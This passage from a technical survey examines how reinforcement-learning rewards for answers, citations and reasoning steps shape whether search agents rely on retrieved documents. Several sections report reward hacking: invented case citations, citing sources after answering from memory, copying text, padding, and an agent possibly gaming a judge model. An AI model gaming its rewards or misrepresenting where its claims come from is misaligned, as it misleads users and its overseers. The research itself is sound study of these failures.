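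Outcome rewards can also improve answers from memory. The instruction-tuned 7B model answered 13.4% of Natural Questions correctly without documents before training, and 27.0% after reinforcement learning without search. Some of the gain may come from learning to phrase answers in the form that exact matching accepts, but the model may also have become better at recalling facts.

Poor search results could teach an agent to rely less on its sources. When Jin and colleagues gave the agent five passages per search instead of three, its average score fell from 43.1% to 40.0%. They suggest that the extra passages were often irrelevant and that the agent may have learned to use retrieved text less. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with a reward that depends only on the final answer.

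### Why two right answers earn the same credit

Suppose GRPO samples two rollouts for the bridge question. In one, the agent searches and takes 1932 from the engineering record. In the other, it remembers 1932, searches anyway and ignores the results. Both earn a reward of 1. A rollout's advantage depends only on its own reward and the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the two rollouts have equal advantages. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to outcome rewards and adds that answering from memory without searching also gets equal credit.

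Jin and colleagues used PPO for most of their experiments. PPO compares the final reward with a second network's prediction at each token, so two right answers can get different credit. But that network is trained only to predict the reward, so grounding gets no credit unless it changes the chance of a right answer.

Even when all right answers get equal credit, the overall effect of training also depends on the wrong answers. Each group in the table has four rollouts for the bridge question, two that take the date from a passage and two that answer from memory.

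| Situation | Rewards for reading | Rewards for memory | Average advantage for reading | Average advantage for memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering record retrieved, unreliable memory | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Engineering record retrieved, reliable memory | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the travel page retrieved, reliable memory | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | +1 |

An outcome reward favours reading the source documents when reading gives more right answers than memory does. This is true in the first row, so training makes reading more common. In the second row, the model learns nothing from the question, and in the third, it learns to trust its memory over the documents.

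The model should ignore the travel page, but the reward can also teach it to ignore a correct document. If the archive corrects the opening year to 1933 but the training data still gives 1932 as the reference answer, a model that answers 1933 based on the corrected record gets no reward.

Outcome rewards on one question can also affect how a model answers others, because the same weights produce all its answers. A habit of reading the source documents that it learns on hard questions may therefore carry over to easy ones. But the model could also learn to read when it is unsure and answer from memory when it is confident, and it would lose no reward by doing so. Only experiments can show which happens.

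Exact matching also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested this on questions with their main evidence deleted. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer 47% of them before Search-R1 training and between 3% and 14% afterward.

### Whether outcome training improves citations

Search-R1 is prompted to give only an answer, so it does not practise citing during training. Its citations could still improve if outcome training made it attend more closely to where information comes from. Khan and Bhuyan looked for this effect with their planting test, which checks whether a citation moves to another passage when a phrase is copied there. They applied the test to three search agents and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from.

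Search-R1 rewarded answers that exactly matched the reference. *ReSearch* (2025) based its reward on F1, which here measures the overlap between the answer and the reference, and on whether the output followed the required format.

The third agent, R-Search, is also rewarded for the evidence it writes out from its searches, so it doesn't test outcome rewards alone. *R-Search* (2025) explains that this text counts in training, unlike the retrieved documents. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), another model answers the question from that evidence, and R-Search earns more reward the closer this answer is to the reference answer.

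The table shows each agent's rate of moved citations minus the base model's, in percentage points. A negative number would mean the agent's citations had improved.

| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

Only one of the twelve differences is statistically significant. On RAGTruth, R-Search's rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.9% for the base model (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.2 to 4.8 points). This difference was not significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the phrase in a random passage, or when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer. Since R-Search was also rewarded for evidence, its result only weakly supports the claim that outcome rewards make citations worse.

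The other results count against a large improvement but do not rule out a moderate one. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. The base model's rate on Natural Questions was 14.0%, so an improvement of that size would have halved it. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, which includes an improvement nearly that large. On RAGTruth, where the base rate was 2.9%, no agent could have improved by 7 points, although the larger sample could reveal smaller changes.

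The design also limits the conclusions. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages. This kept differences in search skill out of the comparison, but an agent may cite differently when it has chosen its own evidence. The test also required a single response with one citation per sentence, a format the agents had not used in training. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, the opposite of what *EchoSpec* found. Khan and Bhuyan suspect the format is responsible, because an agent that would normally search again could only decline. The models' rates therefore come from somewhat different sets of questions.

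There was also no model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning on retrieval data made citations worse and the outcome reward made them better, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The planting test measures citations, and an agent might read more carefully without citing more carefully. However, *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that Search-R1 and ReSearch often failed to use retrieved information in their reasoning, which is some evidence of a problem with reading too.

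### The best case for outcome rewards

Outcome rewards should work best on questions the model cannot answer from memory, and common training sets contain many such questions. Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct questions from four datasets without giving it documents. It correctly answered 14% of the questions from Natural Questions, 15% from HotpotQA, 21% from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3% from MuSiQue. For this model, most questions resemble the first row of the rollout table if the search finds the right passage.

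Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the answers depended on the documents. As in Abbas and colleagues' replacement test, they changed the answer in the retrieved documents and counted how often an agent's answer stayed the same. They used only questions that the agent had answered correctly after searching. The table compares two models, one that they only prompted to search and one that they trained using a version of Search-R1. The last column multiplies the two before it to give a rough number of unchanged answers per 100 questions, which assumes that the agents searched before nearly all their right answers.

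| Model and dataset | Right answers, before → after training | Unchanged when the documents changed | Unchanged per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, Natural Questions | 25.0% → 35.2% | 6.9% → 4.9% | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 35.2% → 41.7% | 6.1% → 4.6% | 2.1 → 1.9 |
| 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.8% → 26.7% | 8.5% → 5.8% | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4% → 42.2% | 7.9% → 5.0% | 2.2 → 2.1 |

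The share of right answers in which the model ignored the edited documents fell by between a quarter and over a third. This is the best evidence here that training on outcomes increases the use of documents. But in three of the four rows, the estimated number of right answers that ignored the documents hardly changed. Training seems mainly to have added right answers that depended on documents, while leaving most answers from memory unchanged. This is the result to expect from the table of rollouts, because rewarding right answers does little to change how the model answers questions it already gets right from memory.

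The comparison also tests more than outcome rewards, because Cheng and colleagues' version of Search-R1 added a bonus for right answers given without a search. The bonus could have led the agent to stop searching on questions it remembered. Those questions would then drop out of the test, lowering the unchanged share even if the agent read no more carefully. A broader score for how answers responded to the edits rose on 2WikiMultiHopQA but fell slightly on Natural Questions.

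The original RAG system also used its documents. Lewis and colleagues tested it on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, it named the right person about 70% of the time. With the 2018 copy it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 copy only 4% of the 2018 leaders. A model that answered from memory would have given much the same names with either copy. But BART, the language model in that system, was small, and a model that has memorized more can answer more questions without using its documents.

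Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether agents' reasoning relied on retrieved evidence that supported the reference answer. After training with only an outcome reward, it did so in 18.6% of rollouts for a 3B Qwen model and 21.9% for a 7B one. Adding a reward for using evidence raised these figures to 55.2% and 60.7%. The paper gives no figure for the untrained models, so the low rates do not show that outcome training reduced the use of evidence.

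Guo and colleagues tracked one related method, which rewards an agent for the final answer and for each step that makes the reference answer more likely. As training continued, the judge classed a growing share of rollouts as driven by memory, even among those that reached the right answer.

These results seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' replacement test, in which about 95% of right answers changed with the documents. Part of the gap arises because Guo and colleagues' percentages for evidence use include rollouts with wrong answers. The methods also measure different things. An agent might guess 1932 and search to check, but it would have switched to 1957 if the passage had said so. The judge might class its reasoning as driven by memory, but the answer would pass the replacement test. The replacement test is better evidence of whether an answer depends on the documents, because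 it changes the documents instead of interpreting the agent's account.

### When the argument holds

A reward for right answers can teach a model to read the retrieved passages if reading them is the most reliable way to earn the reward. For this to be true, the model must be unable to remember or easily guess the answer, the search must find a passage that contains it, and the reference answer must agree with that passage. Questions about private records or recent events often meet the first condition, but yes-or-no questions do not, because a random guess is right half the time.

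Developers can select questions that the model gets wrong without documents, but they would have to repeat the selection as training changes what the model can recall. Such questions are also harder to find for larger models. Abbas and colleagues found that the largest Qwen model took far more of its claims from memory than the smallest did. The results for 3B and 7B agents may therefore overstate how well outcome rewards would encourage a larger model to read the documents.

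Another option is to change the facts. A developer could replace 1932 with 1957 in the passages and the reference answer, so that a model relying on memory would always be wrong. The outcome reward would then strongly favour reading the passages, but it would also teach the model to accept a false date because a passage contains it.

Even under these conditions, the reward applies only to the answer, so developers who want reliable citations have to include them in the reward.

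## Rewarding answers whose claims are cited and supported

To reward citations, developers can score them by asking people to compare cited answers, training a reward model to predict those comparisons, or having a program check each citation. All of these methods score the text of a response, so they can directly promote claims that the cited sources support, but they can increase the model's reliance on those sources only as a side effect.

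### Selecting and preferring supported answers

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained an early model of this kind, the 280-billion-parameter GopherCite, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the model the resulting pages. The model writes a short claim, followed by a quotation from one page. The system allows only text from that page in the quotation, so the model cannot invent or alter a quote.

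Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers rated by people. Raters judged whether each claim was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of the two answers. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, as a user would, so it could not detect a quotation taken out of context.

They used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for selection, in which the system writes many answers and returns the one with the highest score. The table shows how often raters found the resulting answers both plausible and supported. ELI5 is a set of forum questions that ask for longer explanations.

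| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on well-rated answers, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (NQ) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Each column covers only about 120 questions, but the gain from selection is large. The reward model's scores could also determine when the system declines to answer. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the rates for the remaining questions rose above 90% and 80%.

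The results were much worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. This is a failure of source correctness, because the quotation is accurate but doesn't apply to the question. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a model that answers truthfully has nothing to quote.

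Human ratings are expensive. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, build preference pairs from existing question-answering data without them:

1. They take search queries from the dataset MS MARCO, which labels the passages that contribute to each answer, and look up the full documents behind those passages. If a contributing document is missing, they relabel the question as unanswerable. Related documents often remain, so these cases are hard to recognize.
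2. Several open models answer each question from its documents.
3. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labels whether each response addresses the question, whether its facts match the documents, and whether it declines.
4. For an answerable question, the preferred answer addresses the question and matches the documents. The rejected one either misses the question or states facts that the documents do not support. For an unanswerable question, the preferred response declines and the rejected one answers anyway.

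If the only document about the bridge gave no date, a model that answered 1932 from memory would produce a rejected answer, even though the date is right. The pairs therefore discourage answers from memory that the documents do not support. Coman and colleagues also balance the pairs across the models that wrote the answers, so that the reward model does not learn to prefer one model's style.

One study trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of responses and tested them on the 2,000 pairs in ContextualJudgeBench. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, chose the better response 75.2% of the time. The best general-purpose reward model of the same type, trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7%, and guessing would score 50%. About three quarters of the gain comes from two of the benchmark's eight parts. One tests whether the model prefers a refusal when a question is unanswerable (81.6% against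 23.2%), and the other tests whether it prefers concise answers (76.5% against 43.5%). The gain on faithfulness to the documents in question answering was smaller, from 76.8% to 87.2%.

When Coman and colleagues left the documents out of training, accuracy fell to about 57%, so the reward models do need them. But on another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, the 24-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% and the general-purpose one 74.1%. Coman and colleagues argue that this benchmark mostly tests general preferences, since removing its documents lowered the general models' scores by only about four points and raised those of their own. This is reasonable, but a generator also needs to write good answers in general, and a specialized reward model might not reward this. Coman and colleagues leave using the specialized model in reinforcement learning to future work.

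Developers can also train the generator directly on preferences. In *PA-RAG*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a model on cited answers, then apply DPO in stages to teach it to prefer complete answers, then answers that stay complete when the input includes irrelevant documents, and finally correct citations. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall, from 25.7 to 72.8. The preference stages raised it only to 77.2, so fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. The same entailment model corrected the training citations and scored the results, so part of the gain may come from fitting that model's judgments.

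The order of the stages mattered. When Wu and colleagues trained on irrelevant documents immediately after fine-tuning, the share of reference answers that the model included fell from 38.0% to 25.9%.

### Citation rewards that a program can check

If a dataset labels the supporting passages, a program can score citations without a judge model. Let $G$ be the set of passages labelled as supporting and $I$ the set that the model cites. The simplest citation reward is the share of supporting passages that the model cites:

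$$R_{\text{cite}} = \frac{|I \cap G|}{|G|}$$

For the bridge question, $G$ contains only passage 1. Citing passage 1 gives a score of 1, and citing only the travel page gives 0. But citing all three passages also gives 1, because the formula doesn't penalize unnecessary citations.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent RAG*, use a stricter reward in TRACE, a method they earlier called ARENA. The model must write three sections in a fixed order: the numbers of the useful passages, an analysis that combines them, and a short answer. The program then adds up four rewards:

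- Format: 1 if all three sections appear in order.
- Answer: 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference.
- Citations: 1 if the model lists exactly the supporting passages, 0.5 if it lists at least one of them but the two sets differ, and 0 if it lists none.
- Bonus: 10 if the response earned 1 for format, answer and citations.

The next table applies these rewards to a group of four correctly formatted responses about the bridge.

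| Response | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1932, lists passage 1 | 3 | +1.18 | 13 | +1.72 |
| 1932, lists all three passages | 2.5 | +0.51 | 2.5 | −0.44 |
| 1932, lists passage 2 | 2 | −0.17 | 2 | −0.54 |
| 1923, lists passage 3 | 1 | −1.52 | 1 | −0.75 |

The bonus makes the perfect response the only one with a positive advantage. Without the bonus, training on this group would make the model more likely to list every passage.

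Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question came with 10 or 20 paragraphs, typically including two to four that supported the answer. Across three datasets, the average share of exactly right answers rose from 35.7% to 56.3%. A model rewarded only for format and answers reached 49.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not require a citation reward. TRACE also changes how training penalizes drift from the original model, so the citation reward may not account for all of the remaining improvement.

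The average citation reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 68.3 to 91.3 on HotpotQA and from 48.4 to 59.5 on MuSiQue. A model that listed every paragraph would score 50, so the MuSiQue result is only modestly better than that.

Without the bonus, the citation score on HotpotQA fell from 86.2 after 25 training steps to 13.6 after 95, while the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 58.4% to 60.4%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus stops the model from taking shortcuts. But a model that takes shortcuts should earn more reward by doing so, and the three remaining rewards together fell from about 2.44 to 1.60 per test question. That looks more like unstable training than a model exploiting its reward.

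### Rewarding answers, citations and refusals together

Few collections have labels for supporting passages. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, instead use an entailment model to check whether the cited documents support a statement. They train models with GRPO in two stages. The first uses 300 questions that the supplied documents can answer. Besides rewards for format, each statement earns the following:

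| Statement | Answer reward | Citation reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a right answer, correct citation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contains a right answer, incorrect citation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Contains no right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A right answer with an incorrect citation therefore receives no more reward than a wrong answer. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of which are unanswerable from the documents. It adds a reward of up to 1 for declining an unanswerable question and 0.5 for attempting an answerable one.

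The following results are for ExpertQA, which Sim and colleagues did not use for training. All three models write out reasoning before they answer. The scores range from 0 to 100. The answer score counts only reference answers that the documents support, and the refusal score measures how well a model distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

| Model, before → after training | Questions answered | Answer score | Refusal score | Citation score |
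| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% → 69% | 39 → 34 | 42 → 53 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% → 53% | 40 → 40 | 44 → 61 | 43 → 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 98% → 45% | 33 → 38 | 27 → 64 | 23 → 39 |

Training clearly improved refusals and citations, but the answer score rose for one model and fell for another. On the three datasets that supplied the training questions, the average of the three scores rose by 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and by 7.0 for those that don't. Reasoning helped most with recognizing unanswerable questions. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered between 1% and 4% of questions before training and all of them afterward, including those it should have declined.

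Using both stages improved the combined score by an average of 6.8% over the second stage alone. Sim and colleagues suggest that the reward gives a model a less clear signal when it has to learn to answer, cite and decline at once.

They also removed the penalty for incorrect citations. Qwen3-8B then answered nearly every question, although the documents contained answers to only 29.5% of those in QAMPARI. Its refusal score on that dataset fell from 68.0 to 22.8, the same score a model that never declines would get. Without the penalty, a right answer with an incorrect citation earns 0.5 instead of 0, so attempting a doubtful answer brings a higher expected reward. The smaller Qwen3-4B's refusal score changed little because the model already answered almost every question.

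### Long answers without a reference

A long explanation has no single correct wording, so a program cannot compare it with one reference answer. RioRAG, which Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) present in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, builds a checklist from the retrieved pages instead:

1. For each page, extract short factual statements, called nuggets.
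2. Merge the nuggets from all pages into one checklist without duplicates.
3. Reward the answer according to the share of checklist items it covers.

The method needs only questions, so Wang and colleagues took 10,000 from ELI5 and discarded the human answers. Every item that earns credit comes from a retrieved page, so the reward measures how informative an answer is and, to some extent, how well the retrieved pages support it.

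A model could cover more items simply by writing more, so RioRAG reduces the reward for long answers. If $s$ is the share of items covered, $l$ the answer's length and $l_0$ the length allowed without penalty, then a longer answer earns

$$r = s \exp\left[-k\left(\frac{l - l_0}{\tau}\right)^m\right]$$

where $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ control how quickly the reward falls. Suppose $l_0$ is 400 words, $\tau$ is 200, and $k$ and $m$ are 1. A 400-word history of the bridge that covers 70% of the checklist earns 0.70. A 600-word history that covers 90% earns only $0.9 \times e^{-1}$, or 0.33.

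On LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, RioRAG included 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 62.8% for DPO and 49.6% for prompting. On RAGChecker, a benchmark that also measures support, RioRAG's support score was 58.2, compared with 53.1 for DPO and 45.3 for prompting. Training did not use RAGChecker's scores, so this improvement is more convincing than a rise in the reward would be.

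Still, the reward promotes support only indirectly. It gives credit for checklist items and penalizes unsupported claims only for the length they add. The checklist can also contain false items. If the engineering record and the travel page each supply an item, an answer that gives both 1932 and 1923 could earn credit for both, because merging duplicates doesn't identify the correct date.

### Research agents

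Search agents raise another problem, because a question may require a chain of facts and an agent can guess the last one. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward agents for supporting the whole chain. Take the question "In what year did the bridge that replaced the ferry open?" Before training, a language model splits it into statements with blanks: "[bridge] replaced the ferry" and "[bridge] opened in [year]". A judge model then scores a response in three steps:

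1. It checks whether the response names the bridge and the year.
2. It checks whether the cited pages, read together, support each completed statement.
3. It keeps only supported statements that connect to the final answer. An agent therefore cannot earn credit for naming some other bridge that also replaced a ferry.

The citation reward is the share of a response's statements that pass, divided by the highest such share in its group. Only responses with a right answer receive it. With Zhang and colleagues' weights, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns between 0.7 and 1.

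This changes what the agent can learn from questions it already answers correctly. Suppose four rollouts all give 1932, but only two support the whole chain. An outcome reward gives all four an advantage of zero. With the citation reward, the two supported answers receive 1 and the others 0.7, so their advantages are +1 and −1, respectively. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small citation reward would produce the same advantages in this group.

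Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with an outcome reward alone. The table shows average accuracy on their four benchmarks with a 128,000-token context limit.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | Outcome and citation rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4B | 30.3% | 28.7% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

The outcome reward did not improve results at this limit, while adding citations improved them for both models. These benchmarks score answers, so the figures are evidence that checking intermediate facts helps an agent reach the right answer. The benchmarks do not measure whether the agent relied on the pages it cited.

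Developers often have no short reference answer to check an agent's report against, so they score its claims one by one. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model rates whether the cited snippets support each claim fully, partly or not at all, and a separate reward is based on the share of citations that refer to real snippets. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on a similar measure of support and 40% on structure. Well-formed citations that support nothing could therefore still receive up to 40% of that reward.

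### Earning the reward without grounding

Rewarding the form of a citation is the riskiest design. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward encouraged it to produce citations, and citation patterns per response rose from 0.056 to 0.609 during training. The most frequent case name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times across different responses, which suggests a memorized pattern. All 12 names found after training passed the structural check, but some resembled real cases and would need checking against a database. *DR Tulu* rules out invented sources by requiring citations to match a retrieved snippet, and GopherCite does so by allowing only verbatim quotes.

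A model that cites real sources may still cite too many of them. For example, the stage of PA-RAG that trained Llama-2-7B to give more complete answers raised its citation recall on ASQA from 75.7% to 77.7% but lowered its citation precision from 70.2% to 68.3%. Later stages, which taught the model to ignore irrelevant documents and prefer accurate citations, raised precision to 76.8% and left recall at 77.7%. Training can therefore reduce unnecessary citations without losing necessary ones.

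Developers of research agents, which have more pages to cite, have tried other ways to discourage unnecessary citations. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards an agent when its cited documents contain every step needed for the answer, and deducts up to 1 for irrelevant citations. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per response. This limit is a weaker defence, because an agent that needs two pages can still cite 18 others without losing reward.

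A model can also score well by copying text. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to part of the source, which favours copying over paraphrase. A copied sentence can pass both tests of grounding, because the source supports it and the model relied on the source to produce it, but it may not explain anything.

Penalizing length makes it harder to earn reward by copying whole pages. When Wang and colleagues removed RioRAG's length penalty, the share of expected facts in its answers fell from 72.8% to 56.2%, and their measure of information density fell from 138.8 to 91.3. They describe the longer answers as reward hacking, but also report that the reward hardly changed as the answers grew. The penalty clearly helped, though perhaps by keeping training focused rather than by stopping the model from raising its reward with longer answers.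 A reward model can also learn to reject padding. RAGferee's strong results on conciseness are encouraging because that part of the benchmark includes copied text, but they measure how well RAGferee judges answers, not how a generator trained on its scores would write.

A model can also restrict itself to claims that are easy to support. In *DR Tulu*, a claim without a citation gets full marks for recall if the judge decides that it doesn't need one. "Bridges help people cross rivers" could therefore score as well on recall as a cited date for a bridge's opening. When asked why strawberries have seeds on the outside, GopherCite gave the equally empty answer that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this, but raters marked the answer as implausible. Menick and colleagues collected judgements of both support and plausibility because an answer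 can have one without the other.

That safeguard was not completely effective. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement-learning model fell as the system chose from more candidates, possibly because the reward model favoured well-supported answers that did not properly address the question. Sim and colleagues avoid rewarding trivial claims by giving citation credit only to statements that contain a correct answer, and Zhang and colleagues give it only to responses whose final answer is correct. Both methods need a reference answer, which research reports usually lack.

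Post-rationalization is the hardest case to prevent. In TRACE, a model that produces 1932 from its parameters and then cites passage 1 would receive the full 13 points, and the other rewards in this section have the same problem. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the quotation their method produces may not explain why the model made the claim.

Ren and colleagues try to address this by making the model list its passages before it reasons, which they say reduces post-rationalization. This order prevents the model from writing an answer and then searching for a citation, but the model can still settle on 1932 before it writes anything and then list the passage that contains that date. The run without the bonus also gives reason for doubt, because the answers became slightly more accurate while the lists became almost useless. The model may still have read the right passages without listing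 them, but it did not need an accurate list to answer correctly.

PA-RAG's training data is even less suited to teaching reliance. Wu and colleagues created the fine-tuning examples by giving ChatGPT the short reference answers as hints, then correcting its citations after it had written the response. In the final preference stage, the two responses in a pair share the same claim and differ only in the citation after it. The model learns which citation fits a claim that is already written, so these pairs don't train it to change where its claims come from.

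Citation rewards could still increase reliance indirectly. A model has to read 20 paragraphs to find the supporting ones, and reading them lets it answer questions it could not answer from memory. The reward used by Zhang and colleagues also favours an agent that finds evidence over one that remembers the answer and cites nothing. But an agent that remembers the answer can learn to find the evidence too, and then the reward no longer separates them. The planting test gives little reason to expect an indirect effect, since R-Search cited no more reliably than its base model despite being rewarded for evidence. To reward reliance more directly, developers have to examine the reasoning that led to the answer or test what happens to the answer when the passages change.

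## Rewarding reasoning steps that use the evidence

Citation rewards score the finished response. A search agent also writes out its reasoning as it works, and developers can score that reasoning by giving credit when a step draws on the passages the agent has just retrieved. This brings the reward closer to the point where the agent uses or ignores a passage. But the reasoning is still text, so an agent could learn to write as if it had used a passage when it hadn't.

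### Three links in an agent's reasoning

The main example is VERITAS, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Correctness* in October 2025 and later revised. VERITAS defines three links in an agent's trace:

- The *query link* holds if a search query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding thought states or implies.
- The *evidence link* holds if the thought after a set of results validly summarizes them, combines them or draws a conclusion from them.
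- The *answer link* holds if the last thought before the answer supports the answer.

Suppose an agent writes that it needs the year the bridge opened, searches for it, receives the engineering record, writes "The record gives 1932" and answers 1932. All three links hold. The evidence link would fail if the agent read the record and wrote only "I still need the opening year", and the answer link would fail if it wrote "The record gives 1932" but answered 1923.

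Xu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the query and evidence links. For the answer link, they used a program that checks whether the answer appears in the last thought. They also tried an entailment model for this link, but it often rejected short answers that did follow from the thought.

The table gives the HotpotQA scores of four 7-billion-parameter agents. DeSA is another search agent trained with reinforcement learning. A link score of 1 would mean every case passed.

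| Agent | Right answers | Query link | Evidence link | Answer link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

The agents were about equally accurate, but their evidence-link scores ranged from 0.160 to 0.586. Accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether an agent's written reasoning uses what it found. Xu and colleagues state that every agent had a high query-link score, but DeSA did not.

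The second row shows a version of Search-R1 that also earned reward for formatting its output correctly. After receiving results, it often issued another query without discussing them. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit, and then had to give an answer it hadn't reasoned its way to.

Yet its accuracy did not fall, which makes the low scores harder to interpret. On Natural Questions, the agent answered 48.8% of questions correctly with an answer-link score of only 0.032, while the same base model answered 29.7% correctly after reinforcement learning without a search engine. The agent with search almost certainly took many answers from the passages without writing about them. A low evidence-link score therefore means the trace is a poor explanation, but the agent may still have relied on its passages.

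### The VERITAS reward and its results

VERITAS adds two of the links to Search-R1's reward for a right answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer right}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence link}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer link}}$$

Xu and colleagues left out the query link because Search-R1 already scored well on it. In the bridge example, a right answer with both remaining links earns 1.07. An agent that ignores its search results, writes that it remembers 1932 and answers 1932 earns 1.02. An agent that takes the wrong date, 1923, from the travel page and answers 1923 earns 0.07. Good reasoning can therefore never earn more than a right answer. Accuracy fell when the researchers raised the link weights above 0.05.

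Calling Claude for every rollout would be too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller judge to imitate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the evidence link in 27,000 examples from Search-R1's traces, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 24,000 of them. On the remaining 3,000, its labels matched Claude's 90% of the time. One of the researchers also labelled 100 examples by hand, and the small judge matched 91 of those labels while Claude matched 85.

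Training started with the outcome reward alone. The reasoning rewards began after one full pass through the training questions and rose to full strength over the next half pass. The table gives averages over seven datasets.

| Training | Right answers | Evidence link | Answer link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With evidence-link reward | 44.7% | 0.697 | 0.869 |
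| With answer-link reward | 43.9% | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| With both | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| With evidence-link reward, no delay | 43.3% | 0.766 | Not given |

Rewarding the evidence link raised the answer link as much as rewarding the answer link directly. This is encouraging because a program measures the answer link, so the judge's biases cannot directly affect it. The gain in accuracy is also unlikely to be due to luck in training, since three more runs with the evidence-link reward reached 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. However, the comparison model is a single published version of Search-R1.

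Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning made the agent more accurate, but the results for individual datasets fit this poorly. On Natural Questions, the evidence-link score rose from 0.762 to 0.933, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354, but accuracy rose from 38.1% to 42.3%. That dataset and Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, account for about two thirds of the average accuracy gain. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward also reached 41.3% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with an evidence-link score of 0.190. So VERITAS may have improved accuracy in some other way, such as by changing how the agent searches.

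### Is the agent gaming the judge?

The last row of the table shows why the start was delayed. Without the delay, the agent earned a higher evidence-link score but gave fewer right answers. Xu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and suggest that the early reward kept the agent from exploring other ways to reason. An agent could, for example, write "The page says that the bridge replaced a ferry." This summarizes the evidence correctly and may satisfy the judge, but it doesn't help the agent find the date.

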